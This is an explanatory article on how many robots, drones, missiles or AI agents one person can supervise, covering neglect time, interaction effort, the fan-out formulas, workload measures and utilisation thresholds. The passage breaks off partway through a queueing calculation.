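# How many autonomous units can one person supervise? Fan-out from robots to AI agents

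## Supervising several machines at once: what is being counted

Supervisory control means setting goals for automated machines, watching them and stepping in when they need help, rather than operating them by hand. One person can often supervise several machines. Researchers in robotics and human factors (the study of how people and equipment work together) call the number that one person can keep working at an acceptable level at the same time *fan-out*. They have modelled and measured it since the early 2000s. The question of how many one person can supervise now also arises for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with some independence. A *unit* is a single machine or software agent under supervision, and the *operator* is the person who supervises it.

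Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, considered one operator supervising three vehicles that follow the same route through a city. The vehicles drive themselves on ordinary streets but handle traffic circles badly, so the operator takes the controls whenever one enters a circle. The operator can drive only one at a time, and the vehicles have to keep moving, so if two reach circles together, one goes through without a driver. Whether one person can manage all three therefore depends on the gaps between them. On a route with three circles, most of the tighter arrangements fail.

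Small changes to the case alter the answer considerably. If surrounding traffic can narrow the gaps, Nickerson and Skiena conclude that the vehicles must cross the city one by one. If a vehicle may pull over and wait for the operator, one person can again manage three. The operator and the vehicles' driving ability are the same in both versions. The only difference is whether a vehicle that needs help can safely wait for it.

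### Where supervisory control came from

Supervisory control grew out of a problem with delay. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) put a time lag between a person's control arm and the remote arm that copied its movements. Without being told to, most operators began to make a short movement, then stop and wait to see the result. The strategy works, but every pause lengthens the job, and a radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, considered manipulators that would do complicated work on the moon on command from Earth. Under supervisory control, the person sends a goal, and a computer at the far end carries it out using its own sensors. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, later wrote in *Teleoperation, Telepresence,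 and Telerobotics*, a short history of the field, that the method also helped where there was no delay, because avoiding a collision or keeping hold of an object sometimes requires a remote arm to react faster than a distant person can.

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with supervising staff, as Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. A supervisor of people gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. A supervisor of machines follows a similar cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the result. Sheridan and Hennessy already noted that one supervisor with one computer may serve many lower-level control systems, which they called "fanning out". They also noted that the supervisor of a complex system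 cannot be aware of everything at once, so the system has to draw attention to the conditions that need it.

How much attention a unit needs depends heavily on its autonomy. A person driving a remote vehicle by hand can do little else, while a highly autonomous vehicle runs for hours alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, divided this range into ten levels. The person does everything at the lowest level, and the computer decides and acts alone at the highest. At the middle levels, the computer proposes an action and waits for approval, or acts unless the person vetoes it in time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that a designer can automate different functions to different degrees. A system might gather and analyse information by itself but leave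 every choice to a person. They also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work away from them.

Similar scales now exist for AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, places them in a line that runs from Sheridan and Verplank's levels through the well-known levels of driving automation. It adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define by the role of the user. The user may direct every action, share the work, advise an agent that takes the lead, approve only certain risky steps, or just observe. (Feng and colleagues reserve the word "operator" for the first of these roles, which is narrower than the usual sense in research on fan-out.)

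Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. An agent's benchmark scores therefore don't show its fan-out. One person might supervise two copies of an agent that asks about everything, or a dozen copies of the same agent if it is allowed to work without asking.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

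Suppose a delivery company has twelve vehicles on the road and four operators on duty, each assigned three vehicles. The vehicles can pull over and wait. At one moment, an operator is steering her first vehicle through a traffic circle, her second is driving itself along a street, and her third is waiting at the kerb until she is free.

The operator has three units assigned to her. At that moment, two are working acceptably and she is attending to one. The company's staffing ratio, the number of units per operator on duty, is three. All four numbers are correct, and a press release could use any of them to say how many vehicles one person "handles".

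Fan-out refers to the second number, sustained over time. If the company gives her a fourth vehicle that spends most of the afternoon at the kerb, her assignment grows but her fan-out does not. Someone also has to decide what counts as acceptable performance for the task. Nickerson and Skiena contrast city traffic with a team of robots searching earthquake rubble. The search operator may reasonably ignore robots that get stuck and concentrate on those making progress, because a stalled robot does little harm to the search, whereas a car stalled in a traffic circle is a hazard.

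How many units a person can attend to at once depends on the kind of attention. An operator who can watch twenty vehicles on a map may be able to steer only one of them. Nickerson and Skiena distinguish full control of one vehicle, brief periodic checks, and light but continuous monitoring of many vehicles on a map.

The staffing ratio describes an organisation, and it can change when what one person can do has not. If the company brings in a fifth operator to cover lunch breaks, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.4. If it sends each request for help to whichever operator is free, the ratio stays the same even though no operator has assigned vehicles. A fleet whose vehicles rarely need help can have a very high ratio even though each operator deals with one vehicle at a time.

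The ratio can also be below one. *Teams*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, describes drones that typically need at least two people, a pilot and someone to manage the cameras and other sensors. Search-and-rescue robots usually need two or more as well. Some researchers therefore ask instead how many people a fixed group of robots needs, given that those people can hand robots over to one another. The survey treats fan-out more narrowly, as an upper bound on the number of independent robots of the same kind that one person can manage. The maze experiments of 2003–2004 produced a formula for that bound.

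### Workload and how researchers measure it

An operator might keep six units running for twenty minutes at a pace that nobody could sustain for a whole shift. Counting the units would miss this, so most studies also measure workload, the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental and physical capacity. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 68 different definitions of workload. Some treat it as a property of the task, others as the effort a person makes, and others as the gap between the performance wanted and the person's available capacity.

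The usual instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, built it on ratings of ten possible factors from 16 experiments, some of which involved supervisory control. Six scales survived: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they performed. In the full version the person first compares the scales in pairs and picks from each pair the one that matters more to his or her own sense of workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, so the number of times a person picks each scale gives it a weight from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. The overall score is

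workload = (sum of weight × rating) ÷ 15.

An operator might rate mental demand at 80, time pressure at 70, effort at 60, frustration at 40, performance at 30 (a high number means poor performance) and physical demand at 10. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order, the score is 970 ÷ 15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which for the same operator is about 48. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two methods. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others, and equally sensitive in the rest.

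Other measures use the operator's performance or bodily signals instead of self-reports. In the secondary-task method, the operator does a small extra job, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main job leaves little spare capacity. Physiological sensors can record heart activity, skin conductance or brain signals without interrupting the work, but these signals also respond to other things, such as exertion.

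These methods often do not rise and fall together, as they should if they all measured the same quantity. When Babaei and colleagues gave people the NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire after the same computer tasks, they found little evidence that the two agreed or that either detected the differences of interest. This is a serious problem for the NASA-TLX, which NASA calls the gold standard. The result comes from one experiment on ordinary computer use, so it hardly outweighs decades of use in aviation, but it is a good reason to distrust small differences in score. Researchers also have not agreed on the point at which workload becomes too high. In 2006, Hart thought the field was still far from a "redline" that would hold across tasks. A workload score can show that five units felt harder to supervise than four, but showing that five is too many also requires a measure of performance.

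### Awareness, and one decision at a time

An operator who turns to a unit in trouble needs situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening there, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. For the vehicle at the traffic circle, that means seeing the van on the left, realising that it will not give way, and expecting it to cross in two seconds. An operator who has been busy elsewhere has none of this at first, so Nickerson and Skiena assume that attention has to build up shortly before a vehicle reaches the circle.

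Laboratory experiments partly explain why an operator deals with two vehicles one at a time. In these experiments, a person presses one key when a tone sounds and another when a letter appears. If the two signals come a second apart, both responses are quick. If the letter follows the tone by a tenth of a second, the response to the letter is late, commonly by a few hundred milliseconds, even though one signal is heard and the other seen. The standard explanation is a bottleneck in choosing responses. The person can take in the letter while still dealing with the tone, but has to finish choosing the first response before starting to choose the second.

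Babaei and colleagues point out that people do manage some tasks together, which the strict bottleneck theory has trouble explaining. Later theories describe attention as a limited supply that a person can divide, or as several separate supplies. On the second view, a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading competes with watching the road. A spoken alert may likewise disturb an operator less than another flashing window, but it does not help much once two units both need a difficult judgement.

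People who alternate between two simple tasks are slower and make more mistakes just after a switch than when they repeat the same task. Time to prepare reduces the slowdown and the extra mistakes, but usually doesn't eliminate them.

These effects last fractions of a second, but supervising a machine can take minutes. Nickerson and Skiena cite a study of remote driving in which the average intervention lasted 161 seconds. A switching delay of 0.3 seconds would be about 0.2 per cent of that. The operator spends the rest working out what has happened, deciding what to do and doing it, which reaction-time experiments don't measure. The 161-second average comes from one study, and a better interface might well shorten it. A long intervention also contains pauses in which the operator can glance at another unit, at the risk of losing track of the first.

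The laboratory results support the assumption that hard decisions queue up, but we cannot use them to predict how long the queue will be. Sheridan and Hennessy similarly warned that small laboratory studies of supervisory control may leave out critical conditions and are hard to generalise to full-scale operations. They wanted researchers to move back and forth between the laboratory, simulations and real systems.

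### Too much to do, and too little

An operator is overloaded when requests arrive faster than he or she can clear them. Units then stand idle or run into problems, and hurried decisions create further requests. Simulations of missile and drone control in 2007–2008 linked the onset of overload to the share of time that an operator is busy.

Trust affects how soon an operator runs out of attention for more machines. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that a supervisor who doubts a system spends extra time checking its low-level functions and, beyond some point, prefers to do the job personally. Because this depends on how reliable the system seems, a sound unit that looks unreliable can take up as much attention as a faulty one.

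Having almost nothing to do causes different problems. People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half hour. Hart notes that a vigilance task that seems undemanding can have a very high workload because of boredom.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but reduces situation awareness and makes recovery worse when the automation fails. Operators who only monitor a system detect failures later, and then need time to work out its state before they can act. They also watch a system less when it is reliable. Much of this evidence predates AI agents, so applying it to them is an inference, though a reasonable one. Richard and colleagues give the example of an officer who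 approves almost every recommendation from a military planning system. The approval rate rises as the system improves, but also as approval becomes a habit, and the two effects can't be separated using the rate alone. They suggest recording when operators reject a recommendation, and why.

This complicates the plan of making units more autonomous and giving each operator more of them. The extra units may keep a bored operator alert, but when one fails, the operator has all the others to watch too and may not have checked the failed one for an hour. Short trials are likely to miss this problem because ten minutes is usually too short for an operator's attention to lapse, even though it is long enough to see an operator fall behind.

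## The maze experiments that produced the fan-out formula, 2003–2004

The usual formula for fan-out comes from short sessions in which students directed simulated robots through mazes. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Stephen Wood, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, wanted to know whether a new interface made robots easier to direct. Task results alone could not show this, because a team may also finish sooner with smarter robots or an easier maze. So they had to separate how long a robot can work without its operator from how much attention it needs when the operator returns.

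### From neglect time to fan-out

In their 2003 workshop paper *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich began with a very simple robot. The operator gives it a direction and a distance, and it travels until it has covered the distance or hit a tree or rock. Then it stops and waits. Its effectiveness at any moment is the speed at which it approaches the target.

On a single leg of the journey, the robot's effectiveness stays level until it stops, then drops to zero. Because obstacles lie at different distances, the average over many legs falls gradually with the time since the operator last paid attention. Olsen and Goodrich call this a neglect curve. The neglect time, NT, is how long the curve takes to fall to the lowest acceptable effectiveness, which someone has to choose.

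The curve depends on the density of the obstacles and the robot's speed, not on the size of the maze. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down. That is a poor choice if the aim is to reach the target quickly, but it might be sensible if the robot's job is to study the rocks along the way.

Crandall and Goodrich, in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, measured such curves with 40 people, who guided simulated robots in 120 ten-minute sessions. Each person had to leave a robot for set periods to direct a second one or do arithmetic. Performance fell with neglect, and fell further in more complex mazes, under all three control methods. A robot under joystick control achieved nothing almost as soon as its operator turned away, while the performance of one that followed a series of markers on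 a map declined slowly. To derive neglect times from the curves, Crandall and Goodrich set the acceptable level at half of peak performance. A stricter level would have given shorter neglect times and so a lower fan-out.

The formula also needs the interaction effort, IE, which is roughly the time the operator must spend on a robot to get it working well again. The operator attends to the robot for IE, leaves it alone for NT, and then starts again. The share of the operator's time that one robot takes up is its robot attention demand:

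robot attention demand = IE ÷ (IE + NT).

The rest, 1 minus the attention demand, is the operator's free time. If one robot takes up a quarter of the operator's time, there is room for four such robots, so fan-out is 1 divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = (NT + IE) ÷ IE = NT ÷ IE + 1.

Suppose a robot needs 10 seconds of attention and then runs acceptably for 30. Its attention demand is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, the operator's free time is 0.75, and fan-out is 4. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the "plus one" by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. While the original robot runs alone for 30 seconds, the operator can attend to three others for 10 seconds each. With four others, the original robot would pass its neglect time before the operator returned to it.

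This arithmetic works for identical robots that do independent jobs, and only if each one needs help just as the operator becomes free. When two robots need help at the same time, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added that waiting time to the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*.

Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, predicted how fast three-robot teams would finish a search, assuming that the robots' attention demands could not add up to more than 1. When 23 people then directed such teams, the predictions were adequate except in complex mazes with control methods that needed a lot of attention. In those cases, people did much better than predicted because they coped in ways the model excluded.

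In theory, a designer can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or reducing interaction effort, but these goals can conflict. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the logic could take so much effort that the operator has less free time than before.

### Activity time and the 2004 formula

Neglect time turned out to be hard to measure in advance. In their 2004 conference paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood describe putting a robot at a random place in a maze, giving it a random goal, and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently too long to match what happened when people used the robots. Video recordings suggested that this was because operators saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot before it reached them. Operators also set nearby goals because they did not trust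 the robot to find its way round small obstacles. *Fan-Out Revisited*, by Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), later split neglect time into what the robot can do and what the person thinks it can do. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much of a robot's running time the operator spent watching it.

They switched to timing the robots in actual use. Activity time, AT, runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, whether or not the operator is watching. With IT for interaction time, the formula became

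fan-out = AT ÷ IT.

To connect activity time with neglect time, Olsen and Wood introduced the overlap, O, which is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also active:

AT = O × IT + NT.

A car is almost always moving while its driver steers, so O is close to 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, so its activity time is about equal to its interaction time and fan-out is about 1. A factory robot does nothing while an engineer sets it up, so O is 0, but it may work for months after a day of setup, so fan-out is very high.

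Dividing the overlap equation by IT gives

fan-out = O + NT ÷ IT.

If interaction effort is read as interaction time, the 2003 formula gives 1 + NT ÷ IT. The two results are equal only when O is 1, meaning the robot keeps working throughout the interaction. Otherwise the 2003 result is higher by 1 − O.

The two figures differ because the 2003 formula gives the number of robots in the operator's rotation, while the 2004 formula gives the average number that are active at any moment. In a cycle of length NT + IT, an operator can attend to (NT + IT) ÷ IT robots once each, which is the 2003 figure. Each robot is active for only O × IT + NT of the cycle. Multiplying the number of robots by the fraction of the cycle for which each is active gives O + NT ÷ IT, the 2004 figure.

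In the example with 10 seconds of attention and 30 of neglect, the operator cycles through four robots. If a robot stands still while the operator works out what to do with it, only three are moving at any time. If it moves for half of the interaction, an average of 3.5 are moving.

The 2003 and 2004 formulas never differ by more than one robot, which hardly matters for a machine that runs for months but matters a great deal for one that needs almost constant help. If a robot stands still during 10 seconds of attention and then runs for only 2, the 2003 formula gives 1.2 and the 2004 formula gives 0.2. The 2003 figure cannot fall below one, however bad the robot is, but measured fan-out did fall below one in one of Olsen and Wood's tests.

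### What the operator does during an interaction

Giving the command is usually a small part of interaction time. Olsen and his co-authors divide the whole into four parts:

- monitoring and selection: looking over the robots and choosing which one to help next
- context switching: working out what that robot was trying to do and what state it is in
- problem solving: deciding what it should do now
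- command expression: turning the decision into clicks, drags or movements of a joystick.

A computer can take over the selection, but it may select badly. Olsen and Goodrich compare the operator with a security guard whose screen shows each camera in turn. The guard doesn't have to choose a camera but can easily miss a quick break-in. If software instead picks the camera with the most movement, it will keep showing the guard trees on a windy night. Similarly, a program that always directs the operator to the robot making the least progress will keep returning to one with a broken wheel, when it may be best to abandon that robot.

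Automatic selection does not make context switching easier and may make it harder, because the operator doesn't know why the software chose this robot. With a front-mounted camera, the operator also has to remember or look up what lies beside and behind the robot. Olsen and Goodrich thought context switching was probably the biggest contributor to the upper limit on fan-out, whatever the robots could do, but they had not measured this.

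Problem solving depends more on the maze and the robot than on the number of robots. A smarter robot can do some of it for the operator, but if people don't understand its abilities, they ignore them and keep planning every step themselves.

All this means that interaction time is not a fixed property of the interface. Monitoring takes longer with more robots, and so does context switching when the robots are in more varied situations. The formula then has fan-out on both sides. Suppose activity time is 30 seconds and an interaction takes 5 seconds, plus half a second for every robot that the operator has running. Ignoring the extra half-seconds gives a fan-out of 6. Including them means solving

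fan-out = 30 ÷ (5 + 0.5 × fan-out),

which gives about 4.2. If better software doubles activity time to 60 seconds, fan-out rises to about 7.0. That is an increase of two-thirds, where the simple formula promises a doubling. The figures are invented, but any cost that grows with the number of robots has the same kind of effect.

### Counting robots, and running out of task

The most direct way to measure fan-out is to give people more and more robots until their results stop improving, a level Olsen and Wood call the fan-out plateau. This method counts robots by what they add to the task, but it is slow. If the plateau might lie anywhere between 4 and 12 robots, experimenters have to test each team size many times, with tasks that realistically last from 20 minutes to several hours.

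Their quicker method is to give the operator more robots than anyone could use, count the active ones at regular intervals, and take the average, so one run is enough for an estimate. The surplus robots may distract the operator a little, which Olsen and Wood accepted because they mainly wanted to compare interfaces. A more serious weakness is that a moving robot counts as active even if it is achieving nothing, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) pointed out in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*.

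Either method can go wrong if the task has no use for more robots even though the operator could direct them. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation. With only two targets to reach, a third robot adds nothing, however easy it is to direct. Crowding has a similar effect. In the early maze trials, all the robots started in the top left corner and got in each other's way. People tended to concentrate on the robots that got out first and leave the rest behind. Olsen and Wood then spread the robots evenly around the edge of the maze, which is less realistic for a search but removed the bottleneck.

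They also found that a few robots were enough when people could see all the targets from the start, because people only had to plan routes to the targets. When unexplored areas stayed dark, people had to survey the whole maze, which could occupy many more robots. All the later races used dark mazes. In 18 runs in dark mazes by eight people, the number of active robots rose at the start, as the operators got them moving, and then fell as fewer targets remained. An average over the whole run therefore includes minutes when the work left in the maze, rather than the operator's capacity, limited the number of active robots.

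A later experiment shows how easily this can distort a comparison. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo counted active robots every 30 seconds while people used six robots to search five buildings for bombs. People working alone averaged 3.47 active robots. Those working in pairs averaged 2.19 each, but each pair shared six robots, so its members could average more than three each only by directing some of the same robots. Whetten and colleagues attribute the results to task saturation and emphasize that performance did not decline along with fan-out. That reading is generous, because bombs found per person fell from 5 to 3.56, although the drop was not statistically significant in this small experiment.

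### The robo-races

In the first maze trials, Olsen and Wood paid students to work individually after about half an hour of practice with each type of robot. Some made little effort, and the videos showed they could easily have kept more robots busy. The researchers then put eight people in a room with identical computers and mazes, and gave cash prizes for first, second and third place in each race. Fan-out became much higher and more uniform. The race figures therefore show what students could do in a short contest for cash, which is probably more than most people could keep up for a working day.

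Each person used 18 simulated robots to find 10 targets in a dark maze. The robots came in three types. The "simple" robot went straight towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles as long as it could still get closer to the goal, but got trapped in dead ends. The "plan" robot could detect everything within a certain radius and work out the best route through that area, so only larger dead ends trapped it. The operator directed all three types the same way, by dragging a small square to where the robot should go.

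Nobody could measure interaction time directly because most of it passes in the operator's head, so Olsen and Wood divided activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort. Because the three types of robot had identical controls, this figure should be the same for all of them if the formula was right and interaction time depended on the interface. In the first experiment, obstacles filled 35 per cent of the maze. In the second, they filled 22 per cent. The third repeated the first on a smaller display, 800 by 600 pixels instead of 1600 by 1200, so people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

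| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Effort | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Effort | Fan-out, 35% obstacles, small display | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 | 1.12 | 4.48 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 | 2.47 | 3.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 | 3.97 | 3.63 |

The first two comparisons support the formula fairly well. At 35 per cent obstacles, the plan robot's activity time was 3.3 times the simple robot's (14.42 against 4.36), and its fan-out was 3.5 times as high. With fewer obstacles, the plan robot's activity time rose to 24.18 and its fan-out to 9.09. Fan-out varied about sixfold across the two comparisons, while interaction effort stayed between 2.69 and 3.38. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in effort between the robot types at either obstacle density.

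That is weaker than showing that effort is constant. At 22 per cent obstacles, effort was 26 per cent higher for the bounce robot than for the plan robot, and Olsen and Wood counted this as no difference. On the small display, effort rose by 25 per cent for the bounce robot and 26 per cent for the plan robot, and they took this as a sign that the interface was worse. They were surely right that scrolling makes the job harder. But if a gap of that size can arise by chance between robots with the same interface, a single comparison of two interfaces needs a bigger gap, or many more races, to be convincing.

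With the small display, effort for the simple robot rose by 46 per cent, and this time it differed significantly from effort for the other two, although all three still had the same controls. Olsen and Wood noticed that people with simple robots spent nearly all their time giving commands to a single robot and did very little planning. At a fan-out of 1.12, the operator is close to driving one robot by hand, and the balance between commanding and planning changes.

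To look into this, they ran a fourth meeting in which they changed only the robots' speed. A faster robot meets the next obstacle sooner, so its activity time and fan-out should fall while effort stays the same. For the simple robot, fan-out fell from 2.54 at the lowest speed to 0.89 at the highest, which means that people could not even keep one robot moving all the time. Effort barely changed between the lowest and middle speeds (3.05 and 3.09) but rose to 3.67 at the highest. The bounce robot gave these results:

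| Speed setting | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.44 | 13.54 | 3.51 |
| 6 | 3.11 | 9.60 | 3.10 |
| 9 | 1.97 | 5.76 | 2.94 |
| 12 | 1.82 | 4.42 | 2.51 |
| 15 | 1.62 | 4.04 | 2.53 |

Here effort fell along with fan-out, by 28 per cent from the slowest robots to the fastest. Olsen and Wood attribute this to people spending less time on monitoring and context switching when they had fewer active robots. This is plausible and fits Olsen and Goodrich's 2003 claim that interaction effort grows with fan-out. But the simple robot's effort had risen when fan-out got very low. That needed a different explanation, which Olsen and Wood found only after seeing the small-display results. They concluded that the formula does not fully describe what happens, especially when fan-out is very low.

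The speed test also shows why a high fan-out is not always desirable. If the speed settings are proportional to actual speed, multiplying fan-out by the setting gives a rough estimate of how much ground the robots covered. For the bounce robot, this product rises from about 13 at the lowest speed to about 24 at the highest, so one person covered more ground with fewer than two fast robots than with more than four slow ones.

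### Does the formula test itself?

Olsen and Wood used the formula to calculate interaction effort, then used that result to test the same formula. They acknowledged that proving the formula would require a direct measurement of interaction time, which they didn't have.

Interaction effort calculated this way equals the average time between the operator's commands, because the robots' total activity time cancels out. Suppose that a race lasts 600 seconds, the operator gives 200 commands, and the robots' periods of activity add up to 3,000 seconds. Average activity time is 3,000 ÷ 200, or 15 seconds, and the average number of active robots is 3,000 ÷ 600, or 5. Interaction effort is 15 ÷ 5, or 3 seconds, the same as the length of the race divided by the number of commands, 600 ÷ 200.

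When someone measures fan-out by counting active robots, interaction effort is essentially the average time between commands. Fan-out then equals activity time divided by interaction effort for any data, even if the operator pays no attention for half the race, so no race could have refuted this equation.

The claim that effort stays the same for different robots, by contrast, could have turned out false. In the races, people gave a command about every three seconds (if the published times are in seconds), whether their robots were stupid or fairly clever, and they slowed down when they had to scroll. This finding about how people work with this interface supports the formula as a rule of thumb. If operators can give only so many commands a minute, a robot that does more per command lets them keep more robots going.

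It does not establish that the time between commands is the time an interaction takes, because idle moments count too. The students who took the money without trying would have scored a higher interaction effort than the racers, even though both used the same interface. A steady figure also does not show that the parts of the interaction stayed the same. People with plan robots had more robots to monitor but less problem solving to do for each, so the two changes may have cancelled out.

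Interaction effort can also mislead designers who use it to compare interfaces, which was its main purpose. For example, an operator might give a robot one destination in 3 seconds, which keeps it active for 15 seconds, or a whole route in 6 seconds, which keeps it active for 60. The route interface looks worse because it takes twice the interaction effort, but its fan-out is 10 instead of 5. Designers therefore need to look at interaction effort, fan-out and the results of the task.

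A fairer test of the formula estimates activity and interaction times without using fan-out, predicts fan-out from them, and compares the prediction with how many units people actually manage. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in testing a mixed-reality headset display for pilots who supervise building-inspection drones. In pilot trials, replanning a drone's route took about 51 seconds and taking manual control about 38. The researchers allowed 5 seconds for sending a recharged drone back up. Weighted by how often each would happen, the average interaction was 24.81 seconds. They set the simulation so that each drone would need attention about once every 263 seconds, which gives a predicted fan-out of 263 ÷ 24.81, or 10.6.

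Xu and colleagues then gave six experienced pilots fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. The pilots supervised 5 to 10 drones effectively while keeping track of the situation, but with larger fleets they increasingly just reacted to problems. This agrees with the prediction about as well as six people and three fleet sizes allow. It is also consistent with 10.6 being a ceiling rather than a comfortable workload. By the same arithmetic, interactions take up 47 per cent of a pilot's time with 5 drones and 94 per cent with 10. At 10.6 the pilot has no spare time, and no two drones could need help at once.

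## Missiles and drones in simulation: busy time and waiting time, 2007–2008

The simple fan-out formula gives the number of units that would keep an operator busy all the time. Two lines of experiments, one with simulated missiles and one with simulated drones, examined what happens as operators approach that point. The missile experiments suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. The drone experiments measured how long each machine waited for help, and most of the waiting was attributed to problems the operator had not noticed.

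### Redirecting missiles in flight

Operators could not redirect older Tomahawk cruise missiles after launch. When the US Navy developed a version that they could redirect in flight, this raised the question of how many missiles one person could supervise. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested this with 42 Navy personnel and published their main results in 2007. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the simulation. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, with launch times, impact times and remaining fuel on a time bar. The other had a table for choosing which missile to redirect, and a chat window. The missiles flew themselves. The operator had to watch them, redirect one when the situation changed, and answer a superior's questions in the chat window.

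Each person had 8, 12 or 16 missiles. New targets appeared every four minutes in the slower sessions and every two minutes in the faster ones. Each combination of missile count and pace had 13 or 14 people. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, reports that performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both speeds. Reviewing such experiments in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), Cummings, Bruni and colleagues therefore put the capacity at up to 12 missiles. Nobody tested a number between 12 and 16, so the decline could begin anywhere in that range.

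New targets appeared just as often for people with 8 missiles as for people with 16. In the fan-out formula, each unit needs help separately, so doubling the units doubles the work. Here, adding missiles meant there were more to compare in each decision and to keep track of between decisions. A limit of 12 for that kind of work may not apply to a fleet of delivery vehicles, each of which gets into trouble separately.

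Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan point to air traffic control, where performance falls at a similar number of aircraft. Controllers also give high-level instructions rather than fly the aircraft themselves, but their instructions go to pilots, who can question a bad one.

A second experiment of the same size failed to confirm the earlier estimates of the limit. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, gave the same three missile loads to 42 students at the University of Virginia. Students may approach the job differently from sailors, and the experiment also varied whether people had the table for choosing missiles. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat 12 as a constant, even for this task.

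The evidence on situation awareness is mixed too. In the 2007 results, awareness was significantly worse with 16 missiles. Three years earlier, Cummings had reported no significant difference between workload levels among 42 Navy participants in the same simulation. She suspected that the chat questions used to test awareness were not sensitive enough, or that they made some people lose track of the missiles.

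The chat questions distracted people. Participants had been told repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and chat came last, yet many answered every waiting question before they turned to an urgent redirection. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering ten seconds after an alert, and these people tended to have lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.29).

### The 70 per cent threshold

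Utilisation is the share of working time an operator spends on tasks, including time spent absorbing information and deciding. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance declines significantly above 70 per cent utilisation and suggested the same figure might help planners decide how many operators other systems need.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, cite earlier research that had already advised keeping operators below the 70 per cent threshold. The missile study's result therefore matched an existing rule of thumb, which is more encouraging than a threshold picked to fit one set of data. But an experiment with only three missile loads can hardly distinguish 70 per cent from 65 or 75.

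If the units never have to wait, a limit of 70 per cent reduces fan-out to 70 per cent of the number that the simple formula gives, so 10 units become 7.

Utilisation measures how much of the time operators work, but not whether they are working on the right thing. The chat window exposed this weakness, because an operator who answers routine questions while a missile needs redirecting still counts as fully busy.

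### Why queues form before the operator is fully busy

One reason to leave an operator spare time is arithmetic, and it would apply even to someone who never got tired or distracted. Suppose each unit works alone for 20 minutes on average and then needs 5 minutes of attention. The simple formula gives 20 ÷ 5 + 1, or 5 units, which would work if the operator could stagger them perfectly.

Now both times vary at random, following an exponential distribution. A unit is just as likely to need help in the next minute whether it has been running for two minutes or forty, and the chance that an interaction will end in the next minute does not depend on how long it has lasted. The operator helps one unit at a time, and any others that need help stand still and wait.

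Take four units. The first step is to find how much of the time none, one, two, three or all four of them need help. When one needs help, the other three are running. Each running unit stops once in 20 minutes on average, so the number needing help rises from one to two at a rate of 3/20 per minute. When two need help, the operator finishes with one of them at a rate of 1/5 per minute. Over a long shift, the number must rise from one to two as often as it falls from two to one, so

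(share of time with one) × 3/20 = (share of time with two) × 1/5.

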